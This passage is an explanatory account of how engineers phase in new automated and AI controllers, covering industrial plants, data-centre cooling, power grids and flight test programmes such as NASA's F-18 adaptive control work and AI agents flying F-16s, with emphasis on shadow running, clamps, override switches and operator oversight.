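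Official rules also require simulations to be checked against the real system. The FAA compares flight simulators for pilot training with records of real flights, using tolerances fixed in advance. In a normal takeoff, for example, the simulator has to match the aircraft's airspeed within 3 knots and its pitch within 1.5°. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems lets manufacturers use virtual tests as evidence if they show that the simulation is credible, including by comparing it with physical tests.

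NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, covers results used in important engineering decisions. Under it, teams assess how well they have checked a model against reality, the quality of its input data and the uncertainty in its results, and report this to the decision-maker. The standard does not set one pass mark for every project, so managers can still accept a weak simulation, but the report should make them aware of its weaknesses.

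Under any of these rules, a simulator is credible only for a particular use. One that matches normal takeoffs to within 3 knots may still be badly wrong when a pilot moves the stick back and forth at full travel just above the runway.

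## From advice to control in industrial plants

Testing in a simulator cannot prove that the simulator's model matches the real plant, so the rest of the evidence has to come from the plant itself. Engineers can introduce a new supervisory controller more gradually than a flight control system because they can connect it to a few basic control loops at a time, and the loops keep working if it fails.

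The usual order is:

| Stage | Who runs the plant | What engineers check |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and tune the basic loops | Operators and existing controls | Valves respond, sensors read correctly, each loop settles |
| Shadow running | Operators and existing controls | The new controller gets the right data, and its commands are within limits and in the right direction |
| Advisory mode | Operators, who may follow the recommendations | Which recommendations operators reject and why, and how the plant responds to the others |
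| Closed loop on a few variables with tight clamps | The new controller, within a narrow range | The plant settles, and switching back works |
| More variables, looser clamps | The new controller, within a wider range | Loops that worked separately do not disturb each other |

A clamp is the range within which the controller may move one of its outputs, such as 2% either way for a steam flow.

### Commissioning a predictive controller

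Model predictive control, the method CERN's engineers chose for their cooling system, is the standard kind of supervisory control in refineries and chemical works. There, the controller sends new setpoints to the basic loops. *MPC*, a review of industrial practice by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, gives a typical interval of 30 seconds to two minutes between calculations. Qin and Badgwell (2003), who surveyed the commercial products, list the controller's aims in order of importance. It should first keep the plant within its limits, then bring the measurements to their best values, then bring its own outputs to theirs, and then avoid excessive movement. If sensors or actuators fail, it should still control as much of the plant as it can. Most products correct their model by adding the latest prediction error to later predictions. For example, if the model predicted 60 °C and the thermometer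 reads 61 °C, the controller adds one degree. This removes a steady error, but it does not help if the model is wrong about how strongly the plant responds to a command.

Engineers start with the valves and sensors because every later stage depends on them. In *Model Predictive Control*, a published conversation between process control engineers, McMillan and Weiner (2013) mention valves that did not respond to any step smaller than 5%. If a new controller signals such a valve to move by 1%, the valve stays still, so the controller keeps increasing the signal until the valve jumps. Such weaknesses are common. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites studies in which 40 to 80% of the basic loops in a plant could be significantly improved.

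Next the engineers test the plant by changing each output in deliberate steps and recording the response. Qin and Badgwell report 8 to 15 steps for each output, in a test that can last 5 to 15 days with engineers on duty around the clock. Testing and building the model often take more than half of a project's time, according to Darby and colleagues. The steps have to be large enough to stand out from the noise, but the plant is still making a product for sale. Harmse's 2004 patent, *Automated closed loop step testing of process units*, describes a way to reduce the risk. A controller tuned to respond slowly, with very cautious limits, keeps running the plant during the test, and the software steps one output at a time while every controlled measurement is within safe limits.

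The engineers then test the finished controller in simulation. Mark Darby told McMillan and Weiner that an output moving in the wrong direction is a common sign of a bad model. He also warned that engineers cannot compensate for a poor model by tuning, as they sometimes can with a simple loop. Model problems may still appear after the controller goes live, and the engineers then have to return to the modelling stage.

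Adding a variable to a live controller makes it recalculate the best combination of all its outputs, so outputs that had been steady for weeks may move. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, describe the same effect when a variable drops out, and consider it more likely in a large controller. They suggest using several smaller controllers where parts of the plant have little effect on each other. Operators can then switch one off without losing the rest, although a single large controller can find savings that the smaller ones miss.

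### What shadow running cannot show

Shadow running lets engineers find missing data, wrong units and absurd commands without risk. But, as at CERN, the old controls still run the plant. The new controller's commands don't affect it, so errors that would build up through feedback stay hidden.

Suppose an operator sets the power of the water tank's heater once a day, and a new program is to take over the job. The tank needs 25 watts more for each extra degree, but the programmer has copied 60 watts from a poorly insulated tank. During shadow running, the operator keeps the water between 59 and 61 °C. The program proposes 60 watts more at 59 °C and 60 watts less at 61 °C. Both changes are in the right direction and small compared with the heater's normal 1,000 watts, so neither looks wrong.

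Once the program is in control, however, an extra 60 watts warms the water by 60/25 = 2.4 degrees instead of one. The tank settles within a day, and each day's error is 1.4 times the last, in the opposite direction:

| Day | Change in power, no clamp | Water, no clamp | Water, heater clamped to 950–1,050 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 59.0 °C | 59.0 °C |
| 2 | +60 W | 61.4 °C | 61.4 °C |
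| 3 | −84 W | 58.0 °C | 58.0 °C |
| 4 | +118 W | 62.7 °C | 62.0 °C |
| 5 | −165 W | 56.2 °C | 58.0 °C |
| 6 | +230 W | 65.4 °C | 62.0 °C |
| 7 | −323 W | 52.5 °C | 58.0 °C |

The clamp keeps the water within two degrees of the target while the daily swing makes the fault obvious, but it does not fix the fault.

Advisory mode might not have exposed the fault. The operator's decisions close the loop, but a cautious operator may apply only half of each recommendation. At 59 °C the heater then gets 30 watts more, which warms the water by 1.2 degrees and leaves it only 0.2 degrees above the target. The water settles within days and the program looks excellent. Engineers therefore need to record both what the program recommended and what the operator did.

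Shadow running can reveal that a model is wrong if the old controls happen to make informative changes. When the operator adds 25 watts, the program predicts a rise of about 0.4 degrees, but the thermometer shows a full degree. If the operator never changes the power, there is nothing to compare. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem with an AI controller for cooling large buildings. The team had less than a year of records, and the old controls had repeated many of the same settings throughout. A neural network trained on these records predicted energy use well, but its predictions often depended on conditions such as the weather and not at all on the settings, so it was of little use for choosing them.

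The researchers caught the fault with a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers should use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot. An early version of the network did not respond when they changed the number of chillers. Choosing the network's inputs by hand helped. For some relationships, the team also had to discard the old records and train only on data from the AI's time in control, although they had about ten times as much of the old data. They therefore could not get some of the data they needed to make the controller good until it had begun to act.

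### Google's cooling system

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended data-centre cooling settings, which staff checked and applied. DeepMind reported a 40% reduction in the cooling bill. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that an AI system was now controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, under the operators' supervision.

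The idea of direct control came from the operators. They said the recommendations had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. They wanted similar savings without the manual work. Their request was a reason to look for an alternative to advisory mode, but it is not evidence that direct control is safe.

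Every five minutes, the direct system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system picks the most efficient combination that satisfies its safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Rejects actions that the AI is not confident about |
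| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against the local control system's own limits |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the equipment in the data centre |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state if the AI violates a limit |
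| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover, like a bumpless transfer |
| Rules and heuristics | Provide conventional control as the fallback mode |
| Human override | Lets operators end AI control at any time and overrules the AI's actions |

The local check is the most useful addition to the advisory design because it still works if the cloud software sends a bad command. But if both layers of verification use the same sensor, a fault in that sensor could cause errors in both.

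Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% when direct control began to around 30% nine months later. They credit this to additional training data, which grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million examples over roughly the same period. One operator was surprised that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

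The 40% saving under advice refers to the cooling bill, while the 30% saving under direct control refers to energy per unit of cooling compared with the years before AI control, so the figures do not show that direct control saved less. Google had also kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The comparison with earlier years is weak evidence that AI control caused the saving, because equipment and working practices can change over the same period.

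### Trials in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues used a stronger comparison when DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested a similar system at two other sites, a university's central cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's existing controls ran the cooling equipment on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller could still affect the results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the existing controls beforehand, so savings over typical controls might be larger. Neither trial covered a full year, and the AI saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment was near capacity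 and there were few ways to run it differently.

The existing controls were the default. The AI could send settings, but the building used them only after an operator turned on a switch. Control returned automatically to the existing system if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no permitted action. Either DeepMind or Trane could also switch the AI off if they were uncomfortable with its choices, and Trane then had to turn it on again by hand.

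The team withheld two decisions from the AI. They used simple rules to set the number of running chillers, because the AI's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead and a chiller was not allowed to turn on and off more than once every two hours. They also left the order in which the chillers ran out of the trial, because its effects play out over weeks.

Limits were hard to write down. Facility managers could tell at once whether a situation was unacceptable, but had never had to list every such situation in advance. The final set had 59 limits on the AI's commands and 24 on the resulting conditions. Some limits contradicted each other, which at times left the AI with no permitted action. In other cases, the existing controls took steps that the AI was not allowed to take. Luo and colleagues found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax the limits.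 The existing controls had already shown that the wider range was acceptable, which is a good reason to loosen a limit.

The AI also learned to work around a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F too high compared with the main supply thermometer, so the AI set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at the permitted 45 °F. This saved energy, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have produced water above the limit until the AI adapted. A repair can therefore be a reason to temporarily tighten a learned controller's clamps.

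### Thirty-five days on a chemical plant

In early 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR gave a learned controller direct control of valves on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Yokogawa (2022) called it the first time AI had run a chemical plant autonomously for an extended period. The column is in Yokkaichi, Japan, and produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The controller had to hold the liquid at the right level and keep the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had been setting the two main valves by hand because rain and snow could suddenly upset the process, and neither simple control loops nor predictive control had been able to handle these disturbances.

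The project began in August 2020, and most of the time before the live run went into preparation:

1. Yokogawa built a simulation from the plant's design data, and the controller learned in it by reinforcement learning.
2. Engineers tested the controller on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong.
3. They tested it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
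4. In advisory mode, operators typed the AI's valve settings into the plant's control system themselves, as described in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later account of the project.
5. The engineers connected the AI to the control system, kept the existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and planned what staff should do if the AI failed.

The controller ran the valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February. The product met its standards, and Yokogawa says people basically had only to monitor. But the AI moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of, and several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it. Asking first gave the manager a chance to judge whether a strange move was a fault. Requiring operators to ask would be dangerous in an emergency, though, so they also need permission to stop the controller at once and explain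 later.

After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. In March 2023, ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, and that the AI model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a shutdown. The second claim would be good evidence of robustness, but Yokogawa's later account says that a refined version came into use in April 2022, just after a shutdown. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, the claim that the model worked unchanged is weaker.

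The controller is now a routine part of the plant. It keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level, and staff want a new model to keep it within about 2%. If the new model fails, they plan to go back to the current one. All these reports come from Yokogawa and its customer, and none includes a count of operator interventions. The year of routine use is stronger evidence than the first 35 days because it covered every season.

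### What approval costs in time

Power companies have measured the cost of waiting for a person more directly. When a tree brings down a local power line, automatic restoration software locates the damage, opens switches on both sides of it, and connects the customers beyond it to a neighbouring line. Some companies let the software do all this alone, while others require a control-room operator to approve the plan first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) compares the two, using a year of outages from April 2013 to March 2014:

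| | With operator approval | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to act | 5 minutes or more | Under 1 minute |
| Customers interrupted, estimate without the technology | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 (35% fewer) | 104,781 (55% fewer) |
| Customer minutes without power, estimate without the technology | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer minutes without power, actual | 7.9 million (47% fewer) | 9.8 million (53% fewer) |

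Full automation was 20 percentage points ahead in customers interrupted but only 6 points ahead in minutes without power, probably because the industry counts an interruption only if it lasts at least five minutes. Suppose a fault cuts off 1,000 customers. Another line can supply 600 of them, but the other 400 have to wait 90 minutes for a repair. If the software reconnects the 600 in one minute, 400 customers count as interrupted, and the total loss across all customers is 36,600 minutes. If waiting for an operator's approval means reconnecting them takes six minutes, all 1,000 count as interrupted, but the total loss is only 8% higher, at 39,600 minutes.

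The companies had different power lines and different kinds of outages, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. By these estimates, the average outage without the technology would have lasted 65 minutes per customer in the first group and 89 in the second. The figures also don't measure the mistakes that approval prevents, such as sending power into a line that a repair crew is working on. For most homes, avoiding such a mistake is well worth five extra minutes without power, but it might not be for a hospital or a chemical works.

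NSTAR, a Massachusetts company, used operator approval as a step toward full automation. Its operators had previously planned and controlled the switching themselves. The company then tested the software on all 166 of its automatic restoration loops. During the tests, the computer worked out the switching plan and an operator had to validate it. NSTAR moved all the loops to full automation in 2013. CenterPoint, in Texas, still required approval in 2014 and planned to try full automation on a few lines before extending it.

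Other companies cannot learn from either example how much testing is enough. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* reports that the industry has no standard performance tests for these systems. The research institute EPRI is developing a framework that would let companies test the systems before full-scale use and give operators more reason to trust them.

### Operators who approve everything

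An approval step adds safety only if the operator sometimes rejects a recommendation. A controller that makes a recommendation every five minutes, as often as Google's system acts, produces 144 in a 12-hour shift. If each one takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes almost five hours. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the operator sees a wrong one about once every seven shifts. After a week of correct recommendations, careful checking seems pointless and approval becomes a habit, as it can for people who supervise AI agents.

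Forbes and colleagues describe a similar outcome with predictive controllers in closed loop, where an operator may hand all responsibility to the controller and blame it for every problem in the process. Staff at Yokkaichi now rate their AI controller as 100% reliable. Its record may justify their trust, but people who expect no faults are likely to be slower to notice one.

A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence for widening a controller's authority, because operators may be approving recommendations without reading them. To find out, engineers can check how long operators take to decide and whether they catch recommendations that later prove wrong. They can also have the controller ask for approval less often. For example, the tank's program could make changes of up to 20 watts by itself, within a limit on the total change, and ask the operator only about larger ones.

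### Controllers that operators switch off

Operators can also reject a controller without telling anyone. Forbes and colleagues warn that an operator who does not understand a controller's move may turn the controller off, possibly for the rest of the shift. In their example, two steam pressures on a paper machine control the paper's moisture at two points. When one pressure reaches its limit, the predictive controller lets the moisture at the first point drift off target to bring the moisture at the second closer to target. The controller is working correctly, but an operator accustomed to separate control loops may think it has overreacted. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators where the controller is taking the process and which limits are active, and discussing such examples with them in advance.

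A controller can also drop out of use months after a successful start. A 2006 article in Oil & Gas Journal estimated that 25% of predictive controllers failed within months of commissioning and another 40% within about three years, for lack of support and monitoring. Only 10% delivered growing benefits. These figures are old and rough, and the article leads into a case study of a product for monitoring controllers, which was a reason to emphasise the problem. The causes it describes are still plausible. Heat exchangers get dirty, valves stick, and the engineers who understood the controller move to other projects. A controller tuned for maximum production may also work badly when sales fall and the company wants to produce less at the lowest cost.

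Some operators leave the controller on but narrow its limits until it can do almost nothing. If the tank's program may choose any setpoint from 55 to 65 °C and an operator narrows the range to 59.9–60.1 °C, the records still show the program in use all day. The journal cites surveys in which advanced controllers were running 77 to 86% of the time, but such figures do not measure how wide the controllers' limits were. Engineers should also record who changed each limit and how much of the time the controller is at its limits.

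Engineers can use the same records to return a controller to full use. If operators have narrowed a range because a valve sticks, the engineers need to repair the valve, test the loop and then widen the range again, rather than persuade the operators to trust the controller.

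## First flights with a new flight control system

A flight control system has to manage the whole aircraft from lift-off to landing, so test crews can't give it control of one part at a time, as engineers can with a new controller and the valves of a chemical plant. If the aircraft is stable enough, the pilot instead takes off in the simplest control mode and adds the computers' corrections at a safe height.

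### Airbus takes off in direct law

The Airbus A380 made its first flight on 27 April 2005, which lasted 3 hours and 54 minutes. Flight International reported that the crew planned to fly almost all of it, including take-off and landing, in direct law, in which the control surfaces directly follow the stick. Test pilot Jacques Rosay told Wings Magazine that the only automatic system switched on was the yaw damper, which stops the nose swinging from side to side. The crew would stay in direct law until they were sure that "all the feedback signals were correct".

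Normal law depends on those signals, so if a technician has wired a pitch sensor backwards, the system will respond to a rising nose by raising it further. In direct law, the same mistake causes a wrong reading on a display but does not move the control surfaces.

Normal law also relies on predictions of how strongly the aircraft will respond. Suppose the engineers expect a short pulse of the elevator to raise the nose at 2° per second, but in flight it raises the nose at 2.4° per second. In direct law, the pilot notices that the aircraft responds more strongly than the simulator did and moves the stick a little less. In normal law, every automatic correction is 20% too strong, which brings the aircraft closer to oscillating. The engineers can restore the intended response by dividing the gain by 1.2, but only after measuring the error in flight.

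Airbus began measuring the A380's responses in normal law on its first flight. The crew sent pulses to the controls so that engineers could compare the responses with their predictions and adjust the feedback. The crew also flew part of the time on autopilot.

The crew also kept other parts of the flight simple. According to FlightGlobal, the A380 took off at 421 tonnes, against a maximum of 560, and flew a long, straight path before Rosay retracted the landing gear, slats and flaps at around 10,000 feet. When the nose came up for take-off on the first flight of an earlier Airbus, the A340-600, the pilot found that the aircraft handled differently than expected. A pilot who discovers this near the ground is better off not also having to deal with a new control law or a change of flaps.

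Airbus used direct law again in 2022 for the A321XLR, a longer-range version of an airliner already in service. Cottet (2022), in *A321XLR First Flight*, sets out the plan. The crew ran the engines on 6 June, began taxiing on 8 June and practised abandoning a take-off at high speed on 13 June. The flight itself followed on 15 June:

1. Take off in direct law.
2. Check the handling with the flaps still out, then begin to explore the range of speeds.
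3. Retract the flaps and check the handling again.
4. Test the cabin pressure, and pulse the controls to see how quickly vibrations die away.
5. Slow down at height, set the aircraft up for landing and check how it handles.
6. Descend, make a practice approach and climb away at 300 feet.
7. Make a second approach and land in direct law.

The crew tried the landing configuration twice before they had to land in it, once at altitude and once on an approach they could abandon. The plan specifies direct law only for take-off and landing.

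This method needs an aircraft that a pilot can fly without computer assistance. Airbus designs its aircraft this way because they must remain flyable after multiple failures, as the Airbus test pilot Lelaie explains in *A380*. Test flights can therefore start in the mode that serves as the fallback for failures in service. An unstable fighter such as the Gripen has no such mode, so its control laws have to work from the first take-off.

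A successful first flight in direct law also leaves the automatic modes untested near the ground, so crews must test them there later. Airbus lost an A330 and its crew in such a test, according to Aerospace Testing International. The crew were demonstrating an engine failure just after take-off, with the autopilot selected and the centre of gravity extremely far back. Each of those conditions is demanding by itself, which is a good reason to add them one at a time.

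### A copy of the old control laws

NASA separated the unknowns more thoroughly in its F-18 fighter tests of adaptive control, which ended in January 2011. An adaptive controller changes its own gains in flight, which might help a pilot keep control after wing damage or the loss of a control surface. *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, by Pavlock, Larson and Less, describes the team's method.

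The F-18 kept its production flight control computers. Beside them the engineers installed a research processor, which could be in one of three states:

| State | Research processor | Who controls the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | Has no part in flying | Production computers |
| Armed | Calculates commands | Production computers |
| Engaged | Calculates commands | Research processor |

The pilot could disengage the research system in several ways, and monitoring software could disengage it automatically. In the armed state, the system runs in shadow mode for a short period before it takes control, and the transfer has to be smooth.

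An earlier set of F-18 research computers had trouble with that switch. Carter and Stephenson (1999), in *Initial Flight Test of the Production Support Flight Control Computers*, report that while the system was armed, the research processor's pitch command drifted away from the production command. Engaging with a gap of more than 2° noticeably jolted the aircraft. On the ground the gap grew by about 1.5° a minute, so the pilot had about 80 seconds between arming and engaging. In flight it reached about 1.8° in 55 seconds, which reduced the time to roughly a minute. The team flew with the fault, made the crew wait for the control room's agreement before each step, and planned to correct the software afterwards.

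The first control laws in the research processor were a copy of the F-18's own. The aircraft should fly exactly as before under the copy, so any difference is easy to interpret. If it rolls more slowly, for example, the fault lies in the new computer or its connections, not in a new control law. In 1998 pilots flew the same manoeuvres under the original and the copy, one straight after the other, and felt no difference. The flight data did not match the simulation exactly, but the mismatch was the same for both, so the simulator was probably the source.

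For the adaptive tests, the team had added a further pair of research computers, and worked through the layers in order:

| Step | What flew the aircraft | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Production control laws, copied into the research processor | The processor and the switch |
| Pass-through | The same commands, sent through the added computers and back unchanged | The added computers, their timing and their links |
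| Fixed controller | A new control law with no adaptation, in the added computers | The control law |
| Adaptive controller, simplest version | One adaptive gain each in pitch and roll | Gains that change in flight |
| Adaptive controller, second version | The same number of gains, with extra logic to adjust them when the aircraft responds badly | The extra logic |
| Adaptive controller, third version | A second adaptive gain in each axis | Correction for pitch and roll disturbing each other |

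At the first step the crew also checked that the system could not be armed when it shouldn't be, and that it disengaged by hand and automatically. The fixed controller flew about as well as the production control laws, apart from small faults such as heavier stick forces. It then served as the standard for judging the adaptive versions.

### What the adaptive versions achieved

An adaptive controller of this type compares the aircraft's response with the response of an ideal model. In simplified form, it changes its gain k at the rate

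dk/dt = γ × command × (desired response − actual response),

where γ sets how fast it adapts. Suppose the pilot asks for a pitch rate of 10° per second, but a damaged aircraft delivers only 6°. If k starts at 1 and γ is 0.01, the gain begins to rise by 0.01 × 10 × 4 = 0.4 per second. It reaches about 1.3 after one second and settles near 1.67, where 6 × 1.67 gives the 10° that the pilot wanted.

An adaptive gain makes the controller useful but also hard to test. Engineers can check a fixed gain at a list of speeds and altitudes, but the adaptive gain k also depends on what the pilot has been doing, because it changes only while the pilot is commanding something. The same aircraft at the same speed may therefore handle differently after a minute of hard turns than after a minute of level flight. NASA wanted to know whether a very simple adaptive controller could pass ordinary flight tests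 and still be useful.

Five pilots flew the adaptive versions on ten research flights. The software simulated failures such as weak damping, in which the aircraft is slow to stop pitching or rolling. The pilots tried to follow another aircraft through a 2 g turn or hold position behind it.

All three versions generally tracked better than the fixed controller when damping was weak. The extra complexity made almost no difference for weak pitch damping, but it helped with roll. It also helped when pitch and roll disturbed each other, where it raised the pilots' ratings to those for an undamaged aircraft. The third version got the best ratings in the 2 g turns, although the aircraft still took more work to fly in those turns than an undamaged F-18.

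The results are encouraging for the failures the team chose. Engineers designed each failure to be difficult but controllable, so the flights are weaker evidence about real battle damage, which can be worse and can change from second to second.

### Choosing where a hard-over is survivable

The engineers let both sets of research software fly only within a restricted region, called the Class B envelope, so neither set had to be perfect. Carter and Stephenson explain that the engineers set the boundary so that the aircraft would survive without structural damage even if a fault drove every control surface to its worst position as fast as the actuators could move.

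For the 1998 flights, the aircraft's structural limits were 6 g upward, 3.5 g downward and 1 g sideways. The software disengaged at 4 g, which left a 2 g margin for any load the control surfaces added before the production computers regained control. The pilots also stayed below 250 knots, and the system disengaged if the aircraft descended through 15,000 feet. The crew tested these limits by arming the system, tightening a turn to 4.2 g and confirming that it had disarmed at 4.0 g.

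By the time of the adaptive tests, the research computers had a second safeguard, the "floating limiter", a boundary that follows the controller's command but only up to a set maximum rate. Ordinary commands stay inside the boundary. A command that changes too fast reaches it and can then change only at that maximum rate. If a surface could normally cross 20° in half a second, a limiter set to 10° per second would stretch the movement to two seconds, giving the monitoring software time to disengage the controller.

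Even so, while pilots were manoeuvring into position for a tracking test in the adaptive tests, the nose unexpectedly made small, unwanted pitching movements, which they called "pitch bobbles". Pavlock and colleagues attribute the surprise to the simulator sessions, in which pilots had often started each test already in position, so nobody had tried the manoeuvres in between. The bobbles were only a nuisance, and the envelope's limits would have contained a worse problem. But an adaptive controller keeps changing its gains between tests, so the simulation should cover the whole flight.

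### Running a test day

The crew and the control room work from test cards, which list the speed, altitude, settings and manoeuvre for each test and the limits at which it must stop. On the F-18 adaptive flights, the pilot and the control room also followed the cards to check each important step aloud, such as selecting an experiment or engaging the research system. Pavlock and colleagues found that these exchanges settled into a rhythm and that unexpected events broke it. They recommend listening for breaks in the rhythm as a sign of stress in the team, which is sensible, though they don't report measuring how well it works.

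Go and no-go criteria list the conditions that must be met before a flight or test may begin, from the weather to the state of individual sensors. Teams write them in advance because people judge a doubtful reading more leniently when the aircraft is fuelled and everyone is waiting.

The 1998 flights show how hard it can be to write a good criterion. During a ground check, the F-18 gave unacceptable error codes for two of the four channels that move its tail surfaces. The crew did all the standard troubleshooting except replacing a flight control computer and found nothing. The aircraft passed a repeat check, so they cleared it to fly. On the first flight, the same codes came back when the crew restarted an engine in the air. They returned to base and replaced one of the computers, and engineers traced the codes to a circuit card in the production part of the system. A stricter rule would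 have required finding the cause before the flight, because a fault that disappears without explanation has not been repaired. But such a rule can also ground an aircraft for weeks over a minor problem such as a loose connector.

During the flight, telemetry sends measurements to the control room, where specialists can watch far more of them than the pilot can. In 1998 they could see whether the research system was armed or engaged and why it had disengaged, while the pilot's displays gave only limited information. Some disengagements were still puzzling, because the research system had registered a failed channel in the production computers and disengaged several times, although those computers reported no fault. A second aircraft, the chase plane, often flies alongside. On the first flight of the A350-1000, the crew of a chase plane observed and filmed the manoeuvres while experts on the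 ground followed the telemetry (Airbus, 2016). NASA took its chase pilots into the simulator beforehand so that they would know which movements to expect from the F-18.

Anyone who sees a problem needs a short, agreed way to stop the test. American military crews, for example, call "terminate" to end one manoeuvre and "knock it off" to end all of them. Crews stop when they hear the call and discuss the reason afterwards. The X-31's crew had no such rule for an airspeed reading that made no sense.

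### Past the flutter speed

The size of each step matters most when the danger grows quickly. In flutter, the air feeds energy into a bending wing faster than the structure can absorb it, and the vibration grows until something breaks. Crews normally test for it by pulsing the controls, as on the A321XLR. If the vibration takes longer to die away at each higher speed, the aircraft is approaching its flutter speed, and the crew stops well short of it.

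NASA flew the X-56A, a small, remotely piloted jet with flexible wings, past its flutter speed. Its control system moved the control surfaces to damp the flutter. Below the flutter speed, the crew of such an aircraft can turn the damping off and the wings will stop vibrating on their own. Above it, the only fallback is to slow down, and the aircraft has to hold together until it is back below that speed.

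An example with illustrative figures shows why the steps have to be small. Suppose the wings vibrate three times a second and flutter begins at 110 knots. Each further 5 knots takes another two percentage points off the damping ratio, which measures how quickly a vibration dies away and is negative when the vibration grows. If the damping system fails, the time in which the vibration doubles is about

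0.11 / (3 × the size of the damping ratio).

If the aircraft can lose 2.5 knots a second, the results are:

| Speed when the system fails | Damping ratio | Doubling time at first | Time to slow to 110 knots | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 knots | −2% | 1.8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.5 times |
| 120 knots | −4% | 0.9 seconds | 4 seconds | 4.5 times |
| 135 knots | −10% | 0.4 seconds | 10 seconds | 12,000 times |

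The crew can survive a failure of the new system at 115 knots, but at 135 knots the wings would break long before the aircraft had slowed down. So a team with this aircraft would first go to 115 knots, pulse the controls with the damping system on, and compare the result with the prediction before trying 120. Eventually the team will reach speeds at which a failure would destroy the aircraft, and by then they need good evidence from the lower speeds that the system will keep working. Using small steps also relies on the damping changing gradually. If it collapses within a single step, the team will get no warning from the measurements at the previous step.

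### AI agents in F-16s

The US Air Force is following a similar order with AI agents in ordinary F-16s, after its flights with the specially built X-62A. Its VENOM programme fits the F-16s with a kit that lets an agent fly them. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights* (2026) describes simulation since 2024 and months of ground tests. In June 2026 pilots flew the modified aircraft to check that it worked properly with the kit. In July an AI agent controlled the flight, with a pilot aboard to monitor it.

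The June flights served the same purpose as NASA's copied control laws. If the agent had flown on the first day and the aircraft had behaved oddly, the engineers could not easily have told whether the agent or the kit was the cause.

DARPA (2026) reports that the kit does not change the F-16's core software and that the pilot can move between human and AI control with one switch. As with the F-18, the trusted system stays intact underneath the new one. A switch only helps if the pilot recognises the problem in time, which is why the X-62A also has automatic safety trips. The next steps are flights with several agents and aircraft, and combat beyond visual range. Neither announcement gives the number of flights so far or how often pilots took over, so they are evidence that the testing followed a careful order, but not much evidence of how well the agents fly.

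### Aircraft with no pilot aboard

DARPA expects the VENOM work to help with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. One of them, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025. The company's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports that within six months it had flown several of the aircraft and made push-button take-offs and landings. In February 2026 the company added mission autonomy, software from Collins Aerospace that decides how to carry out an operator's instructions. Staff activated the software from a ground console, and the aircraft carried out an operator's commands for more than four hours.

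On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

The AI software was not at fault in the YFQ-42A crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the jet has an autopilot, which handles the basics of flying, and mission software, the "AI pilot", which tells the autopilot which manoeuvres to make. General Atomics had introduced the mission software in stages on an aircraft that was already flying, but the autopilot had to work from the first take-off.

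An error in weight or balance is especially dangerous at take-off because an aircraft that has just left the ground has little height or speed to spare while the autopilot corrects itself. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft that is, say, 10% heavier than its autopilot has calculated needs about 5% more speed to take off. If the planned speed is 150 knots, the autopilot will raise the nose about 7 knots too early. In a stable aircraft, the centre of gravity lies ahead of the point where changes in lift act, and the distance between them determines how strongly the aircraft resists pitching. If, for example, the autopilot uses a distance of 20 cm but the true distance is 10 cm, the aircraft resists half as strongly as calculated, and the same movement of the controls changes the nose angle about twice as much.

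In an airliner, a test pilot in direct law would feel that the nose was too light and ease the stick forward. Without a pilot aboard, the engineers have other options, each with a weakness:

- A person on the ground can fly the first take-offs by remote control, if the aircraft is stable enough to tolerate the delay in the radio link.
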